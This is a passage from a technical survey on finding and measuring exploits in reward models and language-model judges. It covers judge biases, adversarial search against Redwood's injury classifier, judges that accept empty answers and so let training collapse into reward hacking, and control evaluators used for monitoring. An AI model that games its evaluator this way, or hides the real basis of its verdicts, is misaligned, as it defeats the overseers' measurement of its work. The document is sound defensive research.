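DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The other four evaluators did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the usual preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Subtracting points for length to offset the usual preference would therefore make these four worse. The wordy versions came from a single rewrite by a small language model, without a control edit, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

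The loss from hedging averaged 22.6 points. All five models also tended to prefer wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers with a hedge. A preference for direct wording would be reasonable if it applied only to correct answers, but here an agent can raise its score by sounding certain whether or not it is right.

The effect of answer order depended on the subject. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the spread across answer positions was only 0.8 to 5.3 points for the four newer models.

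Fein and colleagues also looked for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they calculated how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but individual ones reached 0.4, which corresponds to 16% of the variation in score ranks. These correlations are weaker evidence than the effect of an edit, because answers typical of a particular language model may also be better.

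### Proposing features automatically

Edits can only test features that somebody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models as explainers that suggest candidate features. An explainer receives two answers and the evaluator's ranking of them, and lists specific differences that might account for the ranking. A rewriter then adds each proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The passes and failures are used as preference pairs to train the explainer further.

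This training raised the share of proposals that passed both edits from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the evaluator and the explainer. More than half still failed, even though they were plausible descriptions of real differences between the answers. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass. The test also has no control edit and counts a score change of any size. So a developer should treat the successful proposals as a shortlist and measure their effects with double rewriting.

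Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model write each candidate as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. Their main test used classifiers that decide how two sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. Such an association shows only that a classifier could use the word, so the method goes on to test whether it does:

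1. Run the code on the training data and keep features that go along with a label, both in one part of the data and in another part set aside for confirmation.
2. Look at examples that have the feature but not the label, which are a form of hard negative. Keep the feature if the classifier predicts the label more often for these than for examples without the feature.
3. Have a language model remove the feature without changing the meaning. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
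4. Measure how far the predicted probability of the label falls.

The edits confirmed nine of ten features for a classifier based on the language model BERT but only six for one based on RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. The RoBERTa classifier did not use features linked to contradiction that the BERT classifier relied on. According to the same method, a sentiment classifier used none of the features that correlated with the labels. Analysing the training data alone would not have revealed these differences, so the developer has to test the evaluator itself.

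Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the discovery stages to reward-model data, so they have not shown that the edits work there. Code can easily find a word, measure a text's length or measure the overlap between two texts, but it can hardly detect flattery.

### Reading a judge's reasons

A language-model judge can explain its verdicts, which may be a much quicker way to learn what it responds to. *R-Align* measured how often these explanations were sound. Gemini 3 Pro extracted the decisive points from a reference explanation of each correct verdict and checked whether the judge had mentioned them. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, the judge RRM-32B chose the right answer 74.7% of the time, but its reasoning was unsound in 59.0% of those cases. For example, a judge might correctly prefer the kinder reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but give the reply's bulleted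 list as the reason.

Another judge, Qwen3-14B, was right about as often (74.1%), but its reasoning was unsound in only 40.0% of those cases. When the same language model was trained against each judge, the evaluator score rose steadily in both runs, but the quality of the model's answers kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. With only two judges, something other than the soundness of their reasoning may explain the difference. More capable judges gave unsound reasons less often, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode at 11.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also produced the reference explanations and did the grading.

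An evaluator that gives unsound reasons for its choices may be using the wrong features, but sound reasons are only weak evidence that it is using the right ones. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with an invented label after each, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned them either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations for factual questions but in only 5% for creative writing, although the dates shifted its choices about equally in both. These are older models and the tests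 used only 100 pairs per dataset, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

We have good reason to expect such gaps between a judge's explanation and what decided its verdict. Training usually rewards a judge for the right verdict, whatever explanation comes with it. If the judge gives its verdict first, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. A bias also has the most effect on close decisions, where there are arguments for both answers, so the judge can support either verdict with accurate observations without mentioning the bias that decided it.

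*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a test that does not rely on the judge's explanation being accurate. The test is another single-feature edit: the developer changes a label or stylistic hint, keeps the answers the same, and checks whether the verdict or the explanation changes. The explanations still help the developer choose what to edit. If a judge's explanations often cite good layout, the developer should test layout.

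### Evaluators that behave identically

Edits are less useful when nobody can say which version of an answer deserves the higher score. Suppose some false claims look supported even to careful annotators. An evaluator that learned to detect support and one that learned to predict what annotators believe would then agree on every answer that annotators can label correctly. Samuel Marks calls this extreme case of underspecification the problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers give the same output for every available input, but only one does so for the intended reason. To find out which, the developer has to look at how each classifier produces its outputs.

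In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) solved a simple version of this problem with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier, a single layer on top of the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels just as well as profession did.

SHIFT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the language model's internal activations. These activations are long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. The autoencoder approximates each list $h$ as a sum:

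$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every text, while the strengths $f_i$ vary. Training makes nearly all the strengths zero for any given text. Each direction is an internal feature, and many respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.

The method then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training biographies depends on each internal feature. For this classifier, 67 features mattered.
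2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and decide whether it is relevant to profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.
3. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still at zero.

The table gives the results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched gender, where 50% is chance. The worst group is the one with the lowest profession accuracy.

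| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After step 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After step 4 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Marks and colleagues also tried using the balanced labels to choose which 55 features to remove. This gave the same overall accuracy as SHIFT, 88.5%, but lower accuracy in the worst group, 62.9%. In this task, a person could choose which features to remove by reading them, without the balanced labels.

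### A simpler method did as well

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* showed that this task was too easy to demonstrate the value of sparse autoencoders. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. That classifier used an earlier layer of the language model than SHIFT's. On SHIFT's layer, the accuracy was 86.5%.

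Ten of the 55 features came from the point where the language model has only looked up each word. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. SHIFT may therefore have worked mainly by removing gendered words, and it could fail on look-alikes that don't depend on particular words.

One advantage of SHIFT over deleting gendered words is that the developer doesn't have to know beforehand that gender is the problem, because the list of 67 features could reveal it. But somebody still has to recognise what each feature represents, which is easy with female pronouns. A feature for "supported" and one for "looks supported to annotators" might respond to nearly the same texts. Reading those texts would then not tell the developer which feature was which, or whether the evaluator had learned the right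 distinction.

### Sparse features in reward models

Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders on evaluators themselves. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of internal features. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in format or style to find the features in an existing reward model that respond to format, then suppresses them without retraining. *SAFER* (2025) selects features whose activation differs strongly between preferred and rejected answers to safety-related prompts, then keeps those that GPT-4o rates as most relevant to safety.

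These labels can be wrong. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones to find features of good reasoning. The high-reward solutions were also longer, so a feature that is stronger in them may respond to length or to the presence of a complete solution rather than to good reasoning. Shortening a solution without changing its reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities.

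The list of features can also be incomplete. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) found that general-purpose sparse autoencoders miss rare concepts, and that using specialised ones in SHIFT raised profession accuracy by 1.7%. Missing rare concepts matters here because an exploit may be rare before optimisation.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The paper also compares autoencoders trained on real language models with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and were about as good for editing the model's behaviour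 (0.73 against 0.72). A list of features with sensible descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator uses them. The SHIFT experiment had better evidence, because removing the features improved accuracy on balanced data, but a developer facing this problem in practice would have no balanced data to check against.

One response is to fix the meaning of some features during training. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns an internal feature to each of several properties chosen in advance, such as length, confidence and flattery. It trains each feature to represent its property using controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of an answer, then reduces the influence of these properties on the score. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks that test for such biases. But the method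 loses the main advantage of SHIFT, because it can't reveal a look-alike that nobody listed.

For a known look-alike, a developer may not need a sparse autoencoder at all. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's activations over wordy correct answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$:

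$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct answer was wordy and hardly changed when it was short, so the score depended on that direction. The same approach could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. An edit can therefore reveal a bias that the developer can't isolate inside the evaluator.

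## Searching for inputs that fool the evaluator

Optimisation can find errors in the evaluator that single-feature edits and random samples miss, so the developer also has to search for inputs that score high but should score low.

### How little a clean random test rules out

Suppose a developer labels $n$ randomly drawn answers and finds no exploit among them. If a share $p$ of all answers are exploits, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

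$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ tests find no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or about ten exploits among 10,000 candidates, and one is enough for best-of-10,000 selection to pick an exploit. To show that the expected number of exploits is below one, the developer would need 30,000 clean tests, which is more work than labelling all 10,000 candidates and doing without the evaluator.

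The rule also assumes that annotators recognise every exploit they see and that the tests come from the same distribution as the agents' behaviour. If annotators notice only half the exploits, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The second assumption fails during optimisation. Under best-of-n, the rule still holds for the candidates but not for the ones selected. Reinforcement learning and evolution change the candidates, so finding no exploits when testing the starting agent puts no limit on how common an exploit can become.

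### People, programs and pilot runs

A developer can pay people to find the evaluator's failures. They write an input, see its score and earn money if the score is wrong. People can draw on what they know about the world, and they usually know whether the answer they have written is bad. But they are slow, and once they find a trick they tend to repeat it.

Automated search produces far more attempts. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. A language model proposes likely next words, having been trained on reversed preferences so that it tends to write bad answers. The search picks words that raise the reward model's score, with a weighting that keeps the text coherent. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. Training the language model on the original preferences and picking words that lower the score produces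 good answers with low scores. Someone still has to check the labels, because a model trained to write bad answers will sometimes write a good one. The search can also find text that no agent would write, which matters less for the run ahead.

The third option is a small pilot run, in which the developer briefly optimises some agents against the evaluator and has people label the top scorers. This uses the same agents and the same kind of search as the real run, and it makes much better use of labels. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit that always wins. Taking the top-scoring answer out of 100 for each of 200 questions would put about 19 exploits among the 200 winners. A random sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing none.

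If all 200 winners are clean, the developer can apply the rule of three to the 20,000 answers they were chosen from and conclude that exploits that always win make up less than about 1 in 6,700 answers. Labelling 20,000 random answers would give the same assurance, but here it covers only this agent and only exploits that always win. Even at that rate, up to 14% of winners could be exploits under best-of-1,000, so the pilot should be as strong as the planned run if possible. A best-of-n pilot also can't show what an agent would learn to do through reinforcement learning, so the pilot has to include some training to test that.

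### Redwood's injury classifier

The most thorough early attempt to find and fix a classifier's failures by paying people to search for them came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier that had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The team chose injuries because people without special training could recognise them. They wanted a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

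The labelling instructions for even this simple idea ran to eight pages, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the project. Injuring a vampire counted, but injuring a skeleton or a zombie did not.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples of fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

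1. Contractors wrote examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

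For each new example it added, the team removed an ordinary one, so every retrained classifier learned from the same number of examples. Differences between the classifiers therefore reflect the kind of data, not the amount. Separate labellers judged only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones to be injurious, so a developer shouldn't count a reported failure until someone else has checked it.

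The team then measured how long contractors needed to find one failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure, by hand | Minutes per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Attacks took about twice as long after training, but they still worked. The final classifier was not fooled by most of the examples written against earlier classifiers. Examples that did fool it also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures had been there from the start.

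Random testing did not reveal any of this. On 100,033 fresh examples, 2,447 of them injurious, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries, and the classifier trained after the first round missed three. Such small differences could easily be chance. Even if a classifier had missed none of the 2,447, the rule of three would only have put its miss rate below 0.12%.

These low rates also depended on a very strict cut-off. The filter rejected any continuation with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless examples. This did little harm, because the language model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. A stricter cut-off doesn't help in the same way when agents are optimised to raise the score, because they can keep moving past the cut-off in the direction that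 the evaluator scores more highly.

Redwood Research's later review, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, below the cut-off. Several of the worst failures were similar, with a brief, obvious injury surrounded by text from an unrelated genre.

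The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a passing hint at an injury the day before. The team had asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, which favoured mild injuries because they are the easiest to disguise. A developer who wants to know about serious failures should pay more for finding them.

Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the extra minutes in the table overstate how much better it became at detecting injuries. The classifier also hadn't learned the attacks very thoroughly. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back for validation. The model was small, and it made some mistakes because it misunderstood the story. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a character must press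 a button before a timer runs out or have her legs crushed, and the classifier accepted the continuation in which the timer ran out.

A larger model would probably avoid that mistake, so the project is weak evidence about what a modern evaluator could achieve. It is still good evidence about testing, because a contractor with a simple tool could find a failure in under half an hour even though two misses in 2,447 looked excellent.

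### Judges that accept empty answers

More capable evaluators can fail on much simpler inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. They were training a language model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The model had stopped solving problems and was only announcing that a solution would follow, but the judge kept marking these announcements as correct.

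The team then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained no answer, using five sets of questions. Some of the responses were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were short phrases that introduce a solution. A judge should have rejected all of them. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses and how well they agreed with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa.

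| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added to training | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

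Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Measuring agreement on ordinary responses didn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary responses are rarely empty. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of empty responses and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate was 0.7% on one set of general questions but 28.2% on competition mathematics. Because the rates vary with the questions, a developer should run this test on the questions the agents will face.

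These rates help explain the collapse. An agent that tries to solve the problems is rewarded roughly as often as it is right, so it can earn more by always giving the same empty response if the judge accepts that response more often. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted one empty phrase 90.9% of the time, so even an agent that solved 80% of the problems would have scored higher by always giving that phrase. Best-of-n is less exposed to this exploit because a competent starting agent rarely gives an empty response.

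Common ways of making a judge more careful had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question and leaving only the response and the reference answer reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions.

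Training worked better. The last judge in the table learned from 160,000 ordinary judgements and from 20,000 opening sentences of solutions, with each opening sentence labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared among those 20,000 examples, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But most of the improvement came from the ordinary judgements, which had already reduced the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

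The team then ran an automated search for phrases close in meaning to the ones that had worked, and soon found more exploits. GPT-4o accepted one of these phrases on 16.1% of school mathematics problems. Blocking known phrases would therefore leave others available.

The judges in these tests are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But developers still use weak judges because training requires so many verdicts. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a judge to reward correct answers to factual questions, warns that less capable judges may accept wrong answers when those answers are excessively long. A developer can write empty, irrelevant and overlong wrong answers in an afternoon and try them before running any other search.

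### Can an evaluator ever be good enough?

Some alignment researchers argue that a developer should not rely on making an evaluator robust when the agent aims for a high score, whatever the score is supposed to measure. Such an agent will choose a plan that fools the evaluator over one that does the job if the first scores higher. The more plans the agent considers, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one exploits a mistake in the evaluator. These researchers therefore expect improvements to the evaluator to help only until the agent is capable enough to find the remaining mistakes.

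In one thought experiment, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. In one version he comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about his mother judging that he works hard. At first he behaves the same in both. As he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about her judgement notices what else impresses her and spends his effort on that. The boy who cares about the work has no reason to look for her mistakes.

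The argument doesn't apply to every use of an evaluator in training. An agent that never produces an exploit during training is never rewarded for one, and it may learn the task instead. It can then behave as though it cares about the work. Best-of-n is different because it selects the highest-scoring output, whatever the agent is trying to do.

One reply is that the evaluator only has to be right about candidates that a limited search can reach. Suppose a program generates 10,000 pictures of faces and a flawed face detector picks the best five. Those five will almost certainly be faces, even if some strange pattern would score higher, because the program almost never produces that pattern.

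Picking the best of $N$ candidates applies $\log_2 N$ bits of selection, which is about the amount needed to find something that occurs once in $N$ candidates. Best-of-10,000 therefore applies about 13 bits. If 3,000 random tests find no exploit, the rule of three puts the exploit rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so finding an exploit would take at least about 10 bits. The tests run by the developer in the earlier example therefore could not rule out exploits rare enough to escape testing but common enough for the search to find.

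Critics of the argument point out that the alternative needs good evaluation too. To train an agent that cares about the work, the developer has to reward real work and not an imitation of it. If the evaluator can't tell the two apart during training, the agent may learn to care about the wrong thing.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Redwood's contractors kept finding failures in a classifier for a simple concept, and the collapsed training run exposed an exploit nobody had looked for, so assuming that any fixed evaluator has no exploits would be unwise. But in the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, true quality rose for some time before it fell, so a flawed evaluator can be useful if the optimisation stops early enough.

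One weakness of the reply is that the range of a search is hard to determine in advance. Suppose ten changes in an evolutionary run each occur in one offspring in 100, independently of one another. The starting agent would produce all ten together once in $10^{20}$ attempts, but selection can accumulate them in ten generations of a few hundred candidates each if every change raises the score. Training also makes successful behaviour more common, so the next search starts closer to any exploit that resembles that behaviour.

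*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a model that supplies its training signal, and that the risk grows with the system's ability and computing power. An agent that can reason about how the evaluator works may need only a few attempts to find a mistake that random variation would take millions to reach, so the number of candidates tested can greatly understate how thoroughly the evaluator has been searched for mistakes.

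A pilot that produces no exploits is therefore evidence only about the agent and the amount of optimisation it tested. A developer whose best-of-100 pilot produced none has good reason to go ahead with best-of-100, but needs a new pilot before moving to best-of-10,000, a longer training run or a more capable agent.

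## Measuring quality independently while the agents are optimised

Exploits can still appear after a pilot that found none, so the developer also needs measurements during the run that play no part in optimisation. Human labels are the most direct, but people can't label enough answers to follow every stage. The developer can fill the gaps with control evaluators, which are trained for the same task on different data or with a different random seed and are used only to monitor the run.

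### What to plot

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the agents at one stage of the run), the agents answer the same questions, which the developer keeps out of training. The developer plots the average evaluator score, the average score from each control, and an independent measure, such as the share of answers that annotators judge to be supported. The horizontal axis shows the amount of optimisation, such as the number of training steps or candidates. In an evolutionary run, the developer can re-score part of each generation instead.

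The evaluators' scores need a common scale. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant, so it is safer to plot the change in each evaluator's average score since the start, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for the starting agents' answers.

The table shows how to read the plot while the evaluator score is rising.

| Control with another seed | Control trained on other data | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
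|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The agents are improving |
| Lags | Lags | Rises | The agents are improving, but less than the evaluator score suggests |
| Lags | Lags | Flat or falling | The agents exploit a quirk of this one evaluator |
| Rises | Lags | Flat or falling | The agents exploit a quirk of its training data |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | The agents exploit a mistake that all the evaluators share |

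In the document example, quotation marks would probably produce the last pattern. If supported answers contain more quotations in both sets of training data, both controls will reward them too.

The control score normally lags somewhat behind the evaluator score. In the earlier model with normal errors and equal variances, half of a high score is luck on average, and that luck doesn't carry over to a control with independent errors. The best of 1,000 candidates therefore has an expected evaluator score of 4.58 but an expected control score of only 2.29, even though it is a very good candidate. To recognise an exploit, the developer has to know how large the gap would be without one. Two groups of researchers in drug design disagreed about this.

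### Optimising molecules against a classifier

Drug designers use search programs to propose molecules that a classifier predicts to be active, meaning that they affect a chosen protein. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether such programs exploit the classifier. They used public data on three proteins, known as EGFR, DRD2 and JAK2, and split the molecules for each protein into two random halves with the same share of active ones. They then trained three classifiers:

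- the optimisation classifier, on the first half
- a model control, on the same half with another random seed
- a data control, on the second half.

Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as "active". Renz and colleagues ran three search programs against the optimisation classifier. The first generated molecules by mutation and recombination, the second trained a neural network on the network's own best proposals, and the third moved a swarm of search points through a numerical representation of molecules.

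The optimisation score rose, but both control scores ended up lower than it on average and sometimes fell. The proposed molecules also resembled those in the first half of the data more than those in the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of one classifier and its training data. They advised designers to stop the search when the control scores stop rising. However, the data control takes a large part of the data, which makes the optimisation classifier less accurate.

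### How much the classifiers disagreed beforehand

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto questioned the conclusion of Renz and colleagues, who had assumed that an ordinary molecule with a high optimisation score would also get high control scores. The three classifiers had similar overall accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee that they agree on the highest-scoring molecules. The datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules, of which 40 to 140 were active, so each half could have as few as 20 active examples.

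Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before splitting the rest, then compared the classifiers' scores on the held-out tenth. For the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the mean gap between the optimisation score and the data control score was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the EGFR data, molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimisation classifier scored below 0.2 on the data control. A program that found more such molecules, without exploiting anything new, would have produced a large gap.

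They then worked out how much of the gap during the search this disagreement could explain:

1. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 equal bins, and record the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
2. At each stage of the search, take the optimisation score of every proposed molecule and draw ten control scores at random from the matching bin.
3. Find the range that contains 95% of the drawn scores, called a tolerance interval.
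4. Compare the actual control scores with this range. If they fall below it, the earlier disagreement can't explain the gap.

The method needs no new labels because it only compares classifiers, so Langevin and colleagues could enlarge the held-out set tenfold with close chemical variants that nobody had tested. On all three datasets, the control scores never fell below the interval. The disagreement before the search could explain the whole gap, although the researchers point out that this doesn't prove that the programs exploited nothing.

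The test is also lenient. The interval describes individual molecules, but the control scores compared with it are averages over many molecules. An average can be well below expectation and still lie inside the interval. Comparing averages with averages is stricter. Suppose that, before the run, answers with an evaluator score between 0.8 and 0.9 have an average control score of 0.60. If new answers in the same range average 0.59, nothing has changed, but an average of 0.35 means that the agents now earn high scores in a different way. When the agents score higher than any held-out answer, there is no baseline to compare with, and only the independent measure can help.

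Langevin and colleagues next built two cases in which the classifiers agreed from the start. In one, they took 173 related molecules tested on the enzyme ALDH1, paired 128 of them by similarity, and put one of each pair in each half. In the other, they reused the JAK2 data with 200 trees instead of 100 and required at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one, so that the trees relied less on single examples. No major gap appeared in either case. However, they also started the search from held-out molecules instead of random ones from a large database, so the better-matched classifiers may not be the only reason.

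The exchange shows that a developer should measure the gap between the evaluator and the controls before optimisation and judge later gaps against it. A large gap at the start is still a problem, because it means that equally accurate evaluators would pick different winners. In that case, the evaluator needs better data before the run begins. If the gap starts small and then widens, the developer has reason to inspect what the agents have begun to do.

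Controls can also agree in giving poor molecules high scores. Even in the two well-matched cases, one of the programs proposed molecules with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which are nothing like usable drugs, and all three classifiers scored them highly. The drug-design company Iktos, in its summary of *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023), reports that molecules with high predicted activity often prove inactive when chemists make and test them.

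### Why controls share mistakes

A control trained on separate data can still be built on the same pretrained language model as the evaluator, because developers rarely train evaluators from scratch. Both then start with the same representation of text.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of building reward models on the same pretrained model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 and trained five reward models from each, using different random seeds at both stages. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the medium-sized ones averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. When one reward model selected answers by best-of-n, reward models built on the same pretrained copy scored those answers higher than reward models built on other copies did. Two reward models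 from different copies ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced the agreement further.

A control from the same pretrained model makes an exploit look more like real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues raise this concern about an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then optimised against one and measured quality with the other. A gap opened between the two models' scores, but both models had the same pretraining data, so the true loss of quality may have been larger.

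Using different pretraining seeds does not remove every shared mistake either. In the T5 experiments, summarisers became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for overall quality, and combining reward models from all five copies did not prevent either problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging many evaluators removes their independent errors but leaves the errors they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at once kept raising their combined score while its accuracy on school mathematics fell.

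Correlation between errors also limits what a panel of judges can add. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related, and compared them with the majority of 100 human labels per pair. The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. With independent judges of the same accuracy, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

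Choosing judges from different families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge set-ups to check labels for online shopping and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, three judges from one family count as about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families as about 1.8.

### A training judge against a stronger panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of this kind to monitor training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the evaluator score was the weighted share of criteria met. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive but fairly weak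 model, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and played no part in training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

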